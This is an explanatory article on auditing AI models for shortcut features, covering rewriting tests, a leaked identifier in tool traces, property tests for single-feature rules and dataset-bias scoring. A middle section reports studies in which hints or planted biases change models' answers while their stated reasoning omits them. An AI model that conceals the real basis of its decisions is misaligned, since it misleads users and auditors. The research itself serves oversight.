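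Double rewriting also made a difference on reward models in actual use, giving much smaller effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than plain comparisons did. The company NCSOFT designed one of these models to remove an earlier model's preference for long responses, among other faults. Double rewriting indicated that the improvement was smaller than it looked, and that the newer model might have begun to penalise complexity. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

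Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right average under two assumptions. The rewriter's side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they must add to the score without interacting with the feature. Either assumption can fail. For example, a rewriter that makes letters more formal only when it adds the bedside remark breaks the first assumption, and the remark's measured effect then includes the effect of the formality.

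The second assumption is less likely to hold for a triage model that answers only "urgent" or "not urgent". Correcting a letter's spelling may move it so far from the model's cut-off that the remark can no longer change the answer. The double rewrite then measures the remark's effect in tidy, machine-written letters, which may differ from its effect in the letters doctors send. The feature must also make sense for the text. When asked to make a neutral question about folding clothes negative, the rewriter produced "annoyingly the same size". The team avoided datasets in which this happened often, but had to read the rewrites to find such cases.

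### A clue in a file name

An auditor can also delete a suspected feature everywhere and see whether performance falls. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Tool Traces in Agentic LLMs*, did this with a language model that receives evidence from other programs, called tools. A tool trace is the text of all the tools' outputs in order. The model had to predict whether a T-cell receptor, the molecule an immune cell uses to recognise its target, binds to a given peptide (a short piece of protein). Five tools supplied information such as the structure's stability and similar cases from a database.

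The tools seemed to improve the model's predictions. On 4,898 test cases with peptides from groups absent from the training data, the model with the tools had an AUC of 0.8136. A model without them had an AUC of 0.4928, no better than chance.

Liu and colleagues first looked for text in the tool outputs that revealed the right answer. They trained a simple classifier on short sequences of characters from the training cases and applied it to the test cases. On the full trace it scored 0.4876, which would have suggested that nothing was wrong. They then trained a separate classifier on each tool's output. The classifier for the third tool, which predicts how mutations affect stability, scored 0.6365, while the other four scored between 0.47 and 0.53. Adding the other tools' outputs back one at a time lowered this score at every step until it returned to 0.4876, because the unrelated text obscured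 the clue in the third tool's output.

The most informative character sequences came from a results file name in the third tool's output. The name contained the protein structure's identifier, such as 21009. Identifiers beginning with 21 tended to belong to receptors that bind, and those beginning with 17 to receptors that don't. A table of binding rates by the first two digits scored 0.6967 on the test cases without using any biological information. A classifier that used whole words did not pick up this pattern, probably because a full identifier recurs much less often than its first two digits.

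This showed that the clue was available, but not that the language model used it. Liu and colleagues therefore replaced every identifier in the test prompts with the same placeholder. They searched the whole prompt because the fifth tool also printed the identifier. They didn't retrain the model or change the cases or scoring. As a control, they separately replaced every peptide sequence.

| Text replaced in the prompts | Number of replacements | AUC |
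|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.8136 |
| Structure identifiers | 50,778 | 0.4972 |
| Peptide sequences (control) | 63,674 | 0.8152 |
| Headings, tags and field names | 3,582,603 | 0.5189 |

Without the identifiers, the model did no better than chance. The placeholders alone could have confused the model by making the prompts unlike anything in its training data. The peptide control counts against this explanation, since it involved more replacements and did not hurt performance. The last row makes the explanation harder to dismiss, because removing the headings and field names hurt performance almost as much as removing the identifiers, although the model still answered in the required format. Liu and colleagues treat that row as a check on sensitivity to layout, not as a clean control, because the edit removes many overlapping cues at once.

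Scrambling the identifiers by swapping them between test cases, as in permutation importance, would help here. Every prompt would keep its normal appearance, and only the link between identifier and case would break. It would then be hard to attribute a similar fall in AUC to unfamiliar prompts. The published evidence is still strong for this model, but it covers one biological task, one fairly small language model and one set of tools.

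### Asking the model for its reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reading this text, or asking the model whether the scanner mattered, would be much less work than editing thousands of records. To test how far such explanations can be trusted, researchers have inserted a cue into a question, checked whether the answer changed, and then looked for the cue in the model's stated reasons.

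*CRoS* (2026) uses only questions that the model first answers correctly, then inserts hints that point to a wrong answer, so a changed answer is unlikely to be an ordinary mistake. The questions are open-ended because a model could pick the hinted answer by chance in a multiple-choice test. The score is the share of changed answers for which the reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a larger test on 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints included a suggested answer and information hidden in the question's metadata. They influenced the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29% of those with a hint. In these runs, the share of explanations that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% depending on the model.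 It also varied with the kind of hint. Over all models, it was 53.9% for hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with people and 35.5% for those that appealed to consistency.

Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' preliminary reasoning but only about 28.6% of their final answers. He concludes that the models suppress what they have recognised, but this reads a lot into a keyword count, since a final answer is often just a short summary. The gap is still a practical problem because many suppliers show outsiders only the final answer. The measurement is also uncertain. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 explanations gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and that for one kind of hint, two of the methods agreed hardly more often than they would by chance.

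Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an explanation can leave out a hint without being false, because a short text can't list everything that affected an answer. In their tests on three smaller models, at least 80% of the explanations for changed answers didn't mention the hint. They then sampled many explanations for each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 mentioned it rose to nearly 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. Extra samples made little difference for hints in metadata or visual marks.

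Their objection matters for whether chains of thought are useful at all, but it doesn't help an auditor who wants to skip the edits. Whether the explanation was false or merely incomplete, the hint changed the answer and didn't appear in the text. Asking the model directly is no more reliable. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment that inserted pieces of reasoning into the models' own preliminary text. The insertions reliably changed the output, but the models rarely acknowledged them when asked. Even Qwen3-235B, one of the models that acknowledged them more often, did so only 17.9% of the time when the inserted reasoning was extreme.

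In all these studies, the researchers had to compare the answers with and without the cue before they could know which explanations should have mentioned it.

Hints in exam questions are artificial, but Arcuschin and colleagues found the same gap in more realistic decisions. They compared seven models' answers to paired applications. They flagged a feature if it shifted decisions in one direction and the reasoning cited it in at most 30% of the pairs whose decisions differed. With Claude Sonnet 4, adding a sentence that gave a loan applicant a minority religion raised the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points over 2,500 applications, but the reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair, the reasoning described the same debt-to-income ratio as a serious concern for one applicant and as outweighed by good credit for the other.

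To check the method, the team instructed a model to favour or disfavour particular features and to keep this out of its reasoning. The method detected 85% of these planted biases and got the direction right every time. However, its statistical test only detects a net shift, so it would miss a feature that changes many decisions equally often in both directions, like the one in the XOR model.

A model's stated reasons can also include a feature that has little effect on its decisions. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned applicants' backgrounds far more often than the other models did, sometimes only to call them irrelevant to the loan. Of the 30 features that Arcuschin and colleagues flagged in the other six models, 27 did not meet their criteria for Grok. Ten failed because Grok's reasoning cited the feature, and the other 17 because the edits had no statistically significant effect on Grok's decisions.

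## Testing whether any one feature decides the output

An auditor may not have a particular field to test. The hospital, for example, may only want to know whether the triage model's answers depend on just one of its 1,024 fields. Running the paired test on every field, at 299 pairs per field, would take 612,352 queries. Whether one field determines the answer by itself is a narrower question, and about 300 queries are enough to answer it.

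These tests need inputs whose fields the auditor can set freely, and the auditor sets each field by coin toss. Distances are therefore shares of all possible records, not of the hospital's patients. Coin tosses have the advantage of removing the link between portable scans and urgent cases. That link made even the flawless model agree with the portable field for 95% of patients. Without it, a model that ignores the field agrees with it on exactly half of the records. If a model agrees with a field on 99% of coin-toss records, the field's influence is at least 98%, by the earlier formula for agreement.

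### "Accept" is the alarm

*Proclaiming Dictators and Juntas Or Testing Boolean Formulae* (Parnas, Ron and Samorodnitsky, 2001) introduces the problem with a fable. The country of Eff wants to join an organisation called Pea, which does not admit dictatorships. Eff will not reveal how it turns its ministers' votes into a decision, but it lets Pea's envoy, Tee, set the votes however she likes and see the result. She has to find out whether there is a dictator in as few experiments as possible, but she doesn't have to identify which minister it is. In the hospital example, each of the 1,024 fields corresponds to a minister.

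Tee needs a property tester, which is a randomised procedure that uses few queries. It must accept any function that has a given property and reject any function that is ε-far from having it, with probability at least 2/3 in each case. It may accept or reject functions in between.

Tee's test checks whether the triage model is a single-feature model. "Accept" means that one field decides the model's output on all or nearly all records. This is the bad outcome, not an approval of the model, so Pea turns Eff away when the test accepts.

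"Reject" means only that no single field completely determines the model's output. A correct tester rejects both the XOR model and the majority model, although the portable field has an influence of 1 in the first and 1/2 in the second. An auditor who still suspects that the model relies on the scanner after a rejection has to run the paired test on that field.

The tests described below always accept a true single-feature model, a property called one-sided error. One failed check therefore proves that the model is not a single-feature model, provided that its answers contain no errors. Acceptance is statistical evidence, meaning that a model at least ε-far from every single-feature rule would probably have failed.

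### Three checks

The tester combines two records, *x* and *y*, in two ways. The record *x* ⊕ *y* has a "yes" only in fields where exactly one of them has a "yes", and *x* ∧ *y* has a "yes" only in fields where both do. The same operations apply to answers, with "urgent" counting as "yes", so urgent ⊕ urgent is "not urgent" and urgent ∧ urgent is "urgent".

The auditor first queries the model on the record with "no" in every field. A rule such as "portable means urgent" gives "not urgent" for this record, while the opposite rule gives "urgent". If the model answers "urgent", the auditor reverses all the model's answers from then on, so the checks only need to handle rules of the form "this field means urgent".

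The clearest version of the checks is the one that Goldreich (2016), in *Lecture Notes on Testing Dictatorships, Juntas, and Monomials*, gives:

1. XOR check: draw coin-toss records *x* and *y*, and reject if *f*(*x*) ⊕ *f*(*y*) differs from *f*(*x* ⊕ *y*).
2. AND check: draw *x*, *y* and a third record *r*, and reject if *f*(*x*) ∧ *f*(*y*) differs from *f*(*r*) ⊕ *f*(*r* ⊕ (*x* ∧ *y*)).
3. All-"yes" check: draw a record *s*, and reject if *f*(*s*) equals *f*(*s* ⊕ **1**), where **1** is the record with "yes" in every field.

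The auditor repeats the checks as often as the chosen ε requires and accepts if none of them fails. The last expression in the AND check is a roundabout way of obtaining *f*(*x* ∧ *y*), and the all-"yes" check obtains *f*(**1**) in the same way. The reason for the detour will be easier to see once it is clear what the direct versions do. For five small models, the direct versions give these results:

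| The model answers "urgent" when | XOR check fails | AND check fails | Answer to the all-"yes" record |
|---|---|---|---|
| the scan was portable | never | never | urgent |
| exactly one of portable scan and fever is present | never | 37.5% | not urgent |
| portable scan and fever are both present | 37.5% | never | urgent |
| at least two of portable scan, low oxygen and lung shadow are present | 37.5% | 9.4% | urgent |
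| never | never | never | not urgent |

Only the model that copies the portable field passes all three checks. No single check rules out all four of the other models.

### What the XOR check catches

Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld published the XOR check in 1993 as a test of linearity. Parities are the only functions that always pass it. A parity outputs "urgent" when an odd number of the fields in some fixed set are "yes". A single-feature rule is a parity of one field, the XOR model is a parity of two, and a model that never outputs "urgent" is the parity of no fields.

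It is less obvious that a model which passes most of the time must be close to some parity. O'Donnell proves this in a few lines. For each set *S*, let *c*<sub>S</sub> be the share of records on which the model agrees with the parity of *S*, minus the share on which it disagrees. The squares of all these numbers add up to 1, and

share of checks passed = ½ + ½ × the sum of all *c*<sub>S</sub>³.

Each cube is at most *c*<sub>S</sub>² times the largest *c*<sub>S</sub>. Since the squares add up to 1, the sum of the cubes is at most that largest value. If the nearest parity differs from the model on a share *d* of records, the largest value is 1 − 2*d*. The model therefore passes at most a share 1 − *d* of the checks and fails at least a share *d*.

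For the majority model, these numbers are the coefficients given earlier, ½ for each field and −½ for the three together. Their cubes add up to ¼, so the model passes 62.5% of the checks and fails 37.5%. Its nearest parity is a single field, at distance 25%, so its failure rate is above the guaranteed minimum of 25%.

When *d* is small, the true failure rate is about three times the guaranteed one. The check uses three answers and fails whenever exactly one of them is an exception to the nearest parity. Each answer is the only exception with probability at least *d*(1 − 2*d*), so the check fails with probability at least 3*d*(1 − 2*d*). One of Goldreich's exercises leads to this bound. For *d* = 1%, the check fails at least 2.94% of the time, which cuts the number of queries needed by about two thirds.

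### Why a parity of several fields fails the AND check

The XOR check cannot distinguish single fields from larger parities, so the AND check is needed to separate them. For example, two records show that the XOR model fails the AND check. Let *x* have a portable scan and no fever, and let *y* have a fever and no portable scan. The model classifies both as "urgent", so *f*(*x*) ∧ *f*(*y*) is "urgent". But *x* ∧ *y* has neither a portable scan nor a fever, so the model classifies it as "not urgent".

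The proof for any parity *g* of two or more fields goes as follows. Write yes as 1 and no as 0, and do all sums modulo 2, so that only odd or even matters. Then *g*(*x*) is the sum of *x*<sub>i</sub> over the fields *i* in *S*. Multiplying out *g*(*x*) ∧ *g*(*y*) gives the sum of *x*<sub>i</sub>*y*<sub>j</sub> over all pairs of fields in *S*, including each field paired with itself. The value *g*(*x* ∧ *y*) contains only the terms that pair a field with itself. The two sides of the check therefore differ by

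the sum of *x*<sub>i</sub>*y*<sub>j</sub> over all *i* ≠ *j* in *S*,

and the check fails when this sum is 1.

Suppose *x* is drawn first. Each *y*<sub>j</sub> in the sum is multiplied by the total of *x* over the other fields in *S*. For any one field *j*, that total is the parity of at least one fair coin, because *S* has at least two fields, so it equals 1 with probability ½. When it does, *y*<sub>j</sub> appears in the sum, and its toss makes the sum 1 with probability ½ whatever the other tosses are. The check therefore fails with probability at least ½ × ½ = ¼.

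Goldreich derives the same quarter from the fact that a degree-two polynomial with yes/no variables is non-zero on at least a quarter of inputs, unless it is zero everywhere. Parnas and colleagues work out the exact rate, which is ½ − 1/2<sup>s+1</sup> for an even number *s* of fields and ½ − 1/2<sup>s</sup> for an odd number. The rate is 3/8 for two or three fields, the smallest cases, and approaches ½ as the parity includes more fields. Their analysis of the tester requires a rate of only 1/8.

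The AND check is not enough without the XOR check. As the table shows, the model that requires both a portable scan and a fever never fails the AND check. That model answers "urgent" on only a quarter of coin-toss records, so the auditor could exclude it by also checking that about half of the answers are "urgent". Parnas and colleagues tried combining these two checks without the XOR check. They proved that this simpler test works for models whose distance from the nearest single-feature rule is at most some fixed value below ½. Their argument did not work for the models least like a single-feature rule, which differ from every such rule on almost half of all records. The XOR check avoids this problem because any model that survives it must be close to a parity, and the proof above covers such models.

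### Self-correction

A model that passes the XOR check may still differ from a parity *g* on, say, 1% of records. These exceptions rarely affect the queries on *x* and *y*, because each is a coin-toss record and has a 1% chance of hitting one. That 1% need not apply to the record *x* ∧ *y*, because each of its fields is "yes" with probability ¼. It therefore has about 256 "yes" fields, whereas a coin-toss record has about 512.

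Suppose the triage model follows one rule on records with at least 384 "yes" fields and another rule on records with fewer. Coin-toss records almost never have fewer than 384, so they would not reveal the second rule. But *x* ∧ *y* would almost always have fewer, so the AND check in its direct form would compare answers from two different rules.

Self-correction recovers *g*(*z*) for any record *z* without querying *z*. The auditor draws a coin-toss record *r*, queries *r* and *r* ⊕ *z*, and computes *f*(*r*) ⊕ *f*(*r* ⊕ *z*). Because *g* is a parity, *g*(*r*) ⊕ *g*(*r* ⊕ *z*) = *g*(*z*). Each of *r* and *r* ⊕ *z* is individually a coin-toss record, so each is an exception with probability at most 1%. The combined answer is therefore right with probability at least 98%, wherever the exceptions lie. The AND check uses self-correction to recover *g*(*x* ∧ *y*), and the all-"yes" check uses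 it to recover *g*(**1**).

The all-"yes" check is there to catch a model that never answers "urgent", which would pass both of the other checks. A rule of the form "this field means urgent" must answer "urgent" when every field is "yes", so Goldreich's version rejects such a model. The algorithm that Parnas and colleagues published in 2001 lacks this check and would accept the model.

### The number of fields drops out

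A model that differs from every single-feature rule on at least 1% of records falls into one of three cases, and a different check handles each.

If the model also differs from every parity on at least 1% of records, each XOR check fails with probability at least 2.94%, so the chance that 101 checks all pass is below 5%. If the model is within 1% of a parity of two or more fields, each AND check fails with probability at least 25% − 4 × 1% = 21%, because each of its four queries has up to a 1% chance of hitting a record where the model differs from that parity. Thirteen AND checks are enough to bring the chance that all pass below 5%. If the model is within 1% of never answering "urgent", one all-"yes" check fails with probability at least 98%.

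The auditor needs 358 queries in all: 303 for the XOR checks, 52 for the AND checks, 2 for the all-"yes" check and 1 at the start for the direction of the rule. This total doesn't depend on the number of fields, so 358 queries would be enough for a million fields as well as for 1,024.

As ε shrinks, the auditor needs more XOR checks (1,000 at ε = 0.1%), but the rest of the test stays the same. Theorists write this growth as O(1/ε), meaning at most a constant times 1/ε.

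### A test from the theory of voting

O'Donnell derives another test for dictators from a proof about elections. Suppose that voters rank three candidates, A, B and C, and that society uses the same rule to settle three questions separately: is A better than B, is B better than C, and is C better than A? No voter's ranking gives the same answer to all three, because that would put the candidates in a circle. Condorcet pointed out in 1785 that majority voting can still produce a circle. Arrow's 1950 theorem shows that the only rules that never produce one are those that copy a single voter or always reverse that voter.

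To turn this into a test, the auditor prepares three records. For each of the 1,024 fields, the auditor independently picks at random one of the six ways to assign "yes" or "no" to the three records without giving all three the same value. The auditor then queries the model on the three records and rejects it if the answers are all equal. A model that copies the portable field always passes, because its answers are the three records' values for that field, which are never all equal.

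The majority model can fail this test. Suppose the first record has a portable scan and low oxygen, the second has a portable scan and a lung shadow, and the third has low oxygen and a lung shadow. Each feature is present in two records and absent from the third, yet the model labels all three "urgent".

O'Donnell credits Gil Kalai with the formula for how often a model passes. Let *W*<sub>k</sub> be the sum of *c*<sub>S</sub>² over all sets *S* of exactly *k* fields. Then

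share of tests passed = ¾ − ¾ × the sum over *k* of (−1/3)<sup>k</sup> × *W*<sub>k</sub>.

A single-feature model has *W*<sub>1</sub> = 1 and all the others zero, so it passes with probability ¾ + ¼ = 1. The XOR model has *W*<sub>2</sub> = 1 and passes two thirds of the time. The majority of three fields has *W*<sub>1</sub> = ¾ and *W*<sub>3</sub> = ¼ and passes 94.4% of the time. A majority vote over a very large number of fields passes about 91.2% of the time. In general, a model passes at most 7/9 + (2/9)*W*<sub>1</sub> of the time, so a model that rarely fails must have *W*<sub>1</sub> close to 1. By a theorem of Friedgut, Kalai and Naor, such a model is close to a single-feature rule or its opposite, and again some multiple of 1/ε queries is enough.

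This test suits an auditor for two reasons. First, the hospital's auditor can leave out the XOR check. O'Donnell adds it to exclude rules that reverse a field, but the hospital would be just as alarmed by "portable means not urgent". Second, the test needs no self-correction, because each of the three records, taken alone, is an ordinary coin-toss record.

It needs many queries to catch a model that comes close to passing. For a 95% chance of catching a model that outputs the majority of three fields, the auditor needs 53 tests, or 159 queries. The XOR check catches the same model with 7 tests, or 21 queries. O'Donnell's notes also don't specify the constant in the closeness theorem, so they don't give an exact number of queries for ε = 1%.

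### Naming the field first

An auditor has no reason to accept Tee's restriction against identifying the dictator, the one feature that decides the output. The hospital will want to know which field it is, and finding it saves queries.

The auditor numbers the fields from 0 to 1,023 and writes each number with ten binary digits. In the first query, the auditor sets each field to "yes" if the first digit of its number is 1 and to "no" otherwise. The second query uses the second digit, and so on. If the model copies one field, its ten outputs give the binary digits of that field's number. Suppose the portable field is number 613, or 1001100101 in binary. A model that copies it outputs "urgent" for the first query, "not urgent" for the second and third, "urgent" for the fourth and fifth, and so on.

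An eleventh query, with "yes" in every field, shows whether the model follows a field or its opposite. If the output is "not urgent", the model follows the opposite, and the auditor flips each of the ten digits before reading them. No scheme can always identify the rule with fewer than eleven queries, because there are 2,048 possible rules and ten yes/no answers can distinguish at most 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024.

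The digits always form some number, even when no single field decides the model's output, so the auditor has to verify the result by comparing the model's answers with the named rule on coin-toss records. If the model disagrees with every single-feature rule on at least 1% of such records, the chance that it matches the named rule on all 299 records tested is below 5%. Naming and verifying therefore take 11 + 299 = 310 queries, compared with 358 for the tester with three checks.

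| Number of fields | Naming | Verifying | Total | Three checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 11 | 299 | 310 | 358 |
| 1 million | 21 | 299 | 320 | 358 |
| 1 billion | 31 | 299 | 330 | 358 |

On these figures, the three checks would need as few queries as the method that names the field only if there were 2<sup>58</sup> fields, about 288 quadrillion. An auditor could narrow the gap by using some answers in more than one check, but could not get far below the other method's count. Suppose a model follows the rule "portable means urgent" but reverses its answer on a random 1% of records. Until a query hits one of the reversed answers, the model looks like a single-feature model, and a tester with one-sided error has to accept it. With 298 queries, the chance of missing every reversed answer is still just over 5%. Any such tester therefore needs about 299 queries, and naming the field adds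 only 11.

Parnas and colleagues compare their tester with a more general method that draws random records and searches for any rule consistent with all the answers. The number of records this method needs grows with the logarithm of the number of fields, and a standard bound gives 1,057 for the triage model. Even against this less efficient method, they describe their improvement as "not so much of a quantitative nature". They value the result because the tester's query count does not depend on the number of fields at all, and because the tester works quite differently from a method that learns the rule.

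Such testers are used mainly outside auditing. Goldreich notes that almost the same test had already appeared in work on proofs that a computer can check by reading only a few bits. In that work, the Long Code encodes a *k*-bit message as the complete list of a function's answers, and the valid encodings are exactly the single-feature functions on 2<sup>k</sup> fields. Identifying the field takes *k* answers, which amounts to reading the whole message. The proof system is designed to avoid that, but an auditor doesn't need to.

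### What naming can get wrong

A rejected candidate is not evidence that the model uses that field. Suppose the triage model takes the majority of fields 613 (portable scan), 200 (low oxygen) and 17 (lung shadow). Its answer to each designed query is the majority of the corresponding binary digits of 613, 200 and 17, and together the answers spell out 65 in binary, a field the model never uses. The model's answers match field 65 on about half of the coin-toss records, so verification usually fails within a few queries. The auditor needs all 299 records only when the model is close to the named rule. An auditor who skipped verification, or who reported field 65 as "the most influential" after it failed, would be wrongly reporting that the model relies on that field.

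A model that is almost a single-feature model causes a different problem. If the triage model follows the portable field on 99.5% of records, it lies in the range where a tester may give either verdict. The strict verification passes it only 22% of the time, so in most audits a model that the scanner almost completely controls would get the verdict "reject", which sounds reassuring. The auditor can address this without a larger sample by querying all 299 records instead of stopping at the first mismatch, and reporting the count, for example that the answers matched the portable field on 297 of them. Turning such a count into a formal verdict requires a tolerant test, which must also accept models that are only close to a single-feature rule.

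The designed queries could also hit an exception and get the number wrong, so the auditor uses self-correction again. For each digit, the auditor draws a random record *r*, combines the designed record *z* with it, and uses *f*(*r*) ⊕ *f*(*r* ⊕ *z*) in place of *f*(*z*). This works for rules in either direction because the two reversals cancel, and the auditor then learns the direction from the verification. If the auditor takes the majority of three random records per digit, naming takes 60 queries instead of 11. For a model within 1% of a single-feature rule, the chance of getting the number wrong is then at most 1.2%.

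### More than one feature

A shortcut may use a few features together. For example, the triage model might output "urgent" only for portable scans of patients over 70, in which case it would fail any test for dependence on a single feature. Theorists call a function that depends on at most *k* features a *k*-junta.

Parnas and colleagues extended their checks to rules that require several features at once. The resulting tester needs about 1/ε³ queries, up to logarithmic factors. *Reducing testing affine spaces to testing linearity* (Goldreich, 2016) calls that generalisation "very cumbersome" and instead derives much of it from the XOR check and the single-feature test.

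General *k*-juntas, models whose output depends on at most *k* fields, require a different test. The auditor randomly divides the fields into a number of groups proportional to *k*². To test a group, the auditor repeatedly draws a random record, redraws only the fields in that group, and compares the model's outputs on the two records. If the outputs ever differ, the auditor marks the group. The auditor accepts the model as a *k*-junta if at most *k* groups are marked.

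A model that depends on at most *k* fields always passes, because those fields occupy at most *k* groups and the other groups never change an answer. If more than *k* fields have a noticeable influence, they will probably fall into separate groups and produce more than *k* marks. With *k* = 3 and 48 groups, the chance that at least two of four such fields share a group is at most 12.5%.

The harder case is a model in which every field has only a small influence, such as a majority vote of 1,023 fields. Most of the proof in Goldreich's notes deals with this case. A group's influence is not simply the sum of its fields' influences, but he shows that a random group of these fields is still very likely to have enough influence for the auditor to detect.

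Goldreich's simple version needs about *k*⁴/ε queries, again ignoring logarithmic factors. A 2004 tester by Fischer, Kindler and colleagues needs about *k*²/ε, and they conjectured that no tester with queries fixed in advance could do better. Blais disproved this in *Improved Bounds for Testing Juntas* with a tester that needs about *k*<sup>3/2</sup>/ε. It repeatedly tests random collections of fields and uses how often a collection has no effect to determine whether too many fields matter, without isolating each one. Goldreich also cites a later tester by Blais that needs about *k*/ε queries and is almost optimal.

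Property testing does save queries here. According to Goldreich, finding the *k* features among *n* fields takes at least on the order of 2<sup>k</sup> + *k* log *n* queries. With 1,024 fields and *k* = 3, that expression equals 38, so identifying the features remains attractive. With *k* = 20, it exceeds a million, whereas *k*/ε, the expression for property testing, is 2,000 at ε = 1%. Both expressions omit constant factors, so they show which method needs fewer queries when *k* is large, but not how many queries an actual audit would need.

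All of these testers use only the model's answers. Czumaj and Sohler (2025), in *Property Testing of Computational Networks*, instead test small neural networks by sampling their weights, which an auditor can't do if the supplier sells only answers.

When the test is for reliance on more than one feature, "accept" is also weaker evidence of a problem. A triage model that depends on three fields may be using portable scan, age and registration desk, or it may be using low oxygen, lung shadow and fever, which a doctor might defend. The marked groups help the auditor tell these cases apart. With 48 groups, each holds about 21 fields. The auditor takes two records that differ only within one marked group and received different answers, then changes half of the differing fields from one record's values to the other's to find which half contains a change that matters. About five such steps lead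 to a single field that can alter the answer.

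## Finding candidate features in images, text and records

Halving a group of fields works for a triage record because the record is a list of tick-boxes, but an X-ray has no such list. Even at 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for networks, it has 50,176 pixels. The traces of a portable scanner may be spread across the whole image, so changing one pixel wouldn't be a useful test. Referral letters are no easier to test. Even with tick-boxes, the test for a single-feature model can't identify a field that the model relies on for only some patients. In all these cases the auditor needs a candidate, which is a property that someone can name, recognise in an input and eventually edit.

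The places to look for one differ most in the access they require.

| Where the auditor looks | What the auditor needs | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| The data | Inputs with labels and recorded attributes, but no access to the model | A ranking of attributes that a model could exploit |
| The model's mistakes | The model's answers, the right answers and a tag for the suspected feature | Accuracy where the feature misleads and where it helps |
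| Attribution maps | Usually the model's internals, and often further trained models | Regions of the image |
| Automated proposals | Example inputs, or free use of queries | A list of named candidates |

### What the data would let a model learn

An auditor can start looking for candidate features before querying the model. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, which scores each recorded attribute of a dataset on its utility, meaning how much it reveals about the label, and its detectability, meaning how well a model can infer it from the input.

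Utility is the mutual information between the attribute *A* and the label *Y*,

utility = H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *A*),

where H(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the label, measured in bits, and H(*Y* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the attribute. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, half of them urgent, the uncertainty starts at 1 bit. The portable field is right for 95% of the patients and leaves 0.29 bits, so its utility is 0.71. Low oxygen is right for 80% and has a utility of only 0.28. The scanner therefore ranks above a real symptom, and it takes a doctor to say which of the two is proper evidence. Drenkow and colleagues say as much about their own rankings.

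An auditor can measure how detectable an attribute is by training a separate network to predict it from the input, then computing the mutual information between the predictions and the true values. If the attribute is correlated with an illness that changes the image, the network might predict the attribute by detecting the illness. To prevent this, the auditor can train one network on ill patients and another on healthy ones.

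They applied the procedure to a public collection of 25,331 images of skin lesions, which they sorted into malignant and benign. Some of the scores were:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Drenkow and colleagues resized and cropped every image to the same shape, but a network could still predict the original height. They suggest that year and size are proxies for the camera or the clinic. Skin colour is fairly easy to detect, but it is unrelated to malignancy in this collection, so using it doesn't help a model.

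To see how much a utility as small as 0.05 could matter, the team planted an artificial mark that any network could detect, varied how well it predicted the label, and tested the trained models on images where the mark always indicated the wrong label. When the mark's utility matched that of the real attributes, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, because real attributes are harder to detect than the planted mark and their relationship to the label rarely reverses completely.

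G-AUDIT does not examine the model under audit, so two models trained on the same images would get identical scores even if only one relied on which camera took them. It also cannot assess attributes that nobody recorded.

Text seldom comes with a list of attributes, but each word can serve as one. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue that in tasks that require understanding language, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. Their example is the word "amazing" in a film review, which usually accompanies praise but can also appear in sarcasm or after "not", so a competent reader judges the whole sentence. They concede that a developer who only wants to sort reviews accurately would be right to exploit the word. Their argument applies to tests of whether a machine understands language, not to triage records, where low oxygen is good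 evidence on its own.

Their statistical test is useful either way. Suppose that a word occurs *n* times, that a share *p* of those occurrences carry a certain label, and that the share would be *p*₀ if the word were uninformative. Then

*z* = (*p* − *p*₀)/√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*).

If two labels are equally common, a word that appears in 100 cases, 60 of them with the same label, has *z* = 2. A word that appears in 10,000 cases, 5,300 of them with the same label, has *z* = 6, although its link with the label is weaker. Gardner and colleagues ran the test on SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. With 28,000 different words to test, the cut-off for *z* is about 5. A very large number of words passed it, including "for", "to", "there" and "near".

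Collecting more data doesn't shorten such a list. Suppose the people who write the examples discard a fifth of the negative reviews that contain "amazing" and draw a new example each time. By Gardner and colleagues' formula, 1/(2 − *r*) with *r* = 0.2, 56% of the reviews containing the word will then be positive, instead of 50%. That share stays the same as the collection grows, but *z* keeps rising, so in a big enough collection almost any word with a slight bias becomes a candidate.

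To check whether models had learned these associations, Gardner and colleagues then sent them inputs containing only one word. For a model trained on SNLI, words with a high *z* for a label raised its predicted probability by 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points more than words with a low *z*, depending on the label. For a model trained on a smaller collection, the difference was 2.2 points. This check needs only queries, but a one-word input is unlike the inputs the model receives in use, and a word that changes the prediction on its own may have no effect in a full sentence.

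### Accuracy where the feature misleads

After naming a candidate feature, the auditor can compare the model's accuracy on conflict cases with its accuracy on the remaining inputs. Past logs are enough for this if they include the correct answers. In the example of 1,000 patients, the three models from the earlier comparison give very different results.

| Model | Accuracy on the 950 patients for whom the portable field is right | Accuracy on the 50 conflict cases |
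|---|---|---|
| Copies the portable field | 100% | 0% |
| Majority of portable scan, low oxygen and lung shadow | 96% | 64% |
| Always right, ignores the portable field | 100% | 100% |

When the portable field is right, the majority model is correct if at least one of its two symptoms is also right, which happens 96% of the time. In a conflict case, where the field is wrong, both symptoms must be right, which happens only 64% of the time. The model's overall accuracy of 94.4% does not show this difference.

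Conflict cases are scarce by definition. With 50 of them, the 64% figure has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 350 conflict cases, which means collecting the records of about 7,000 ordinary patients.

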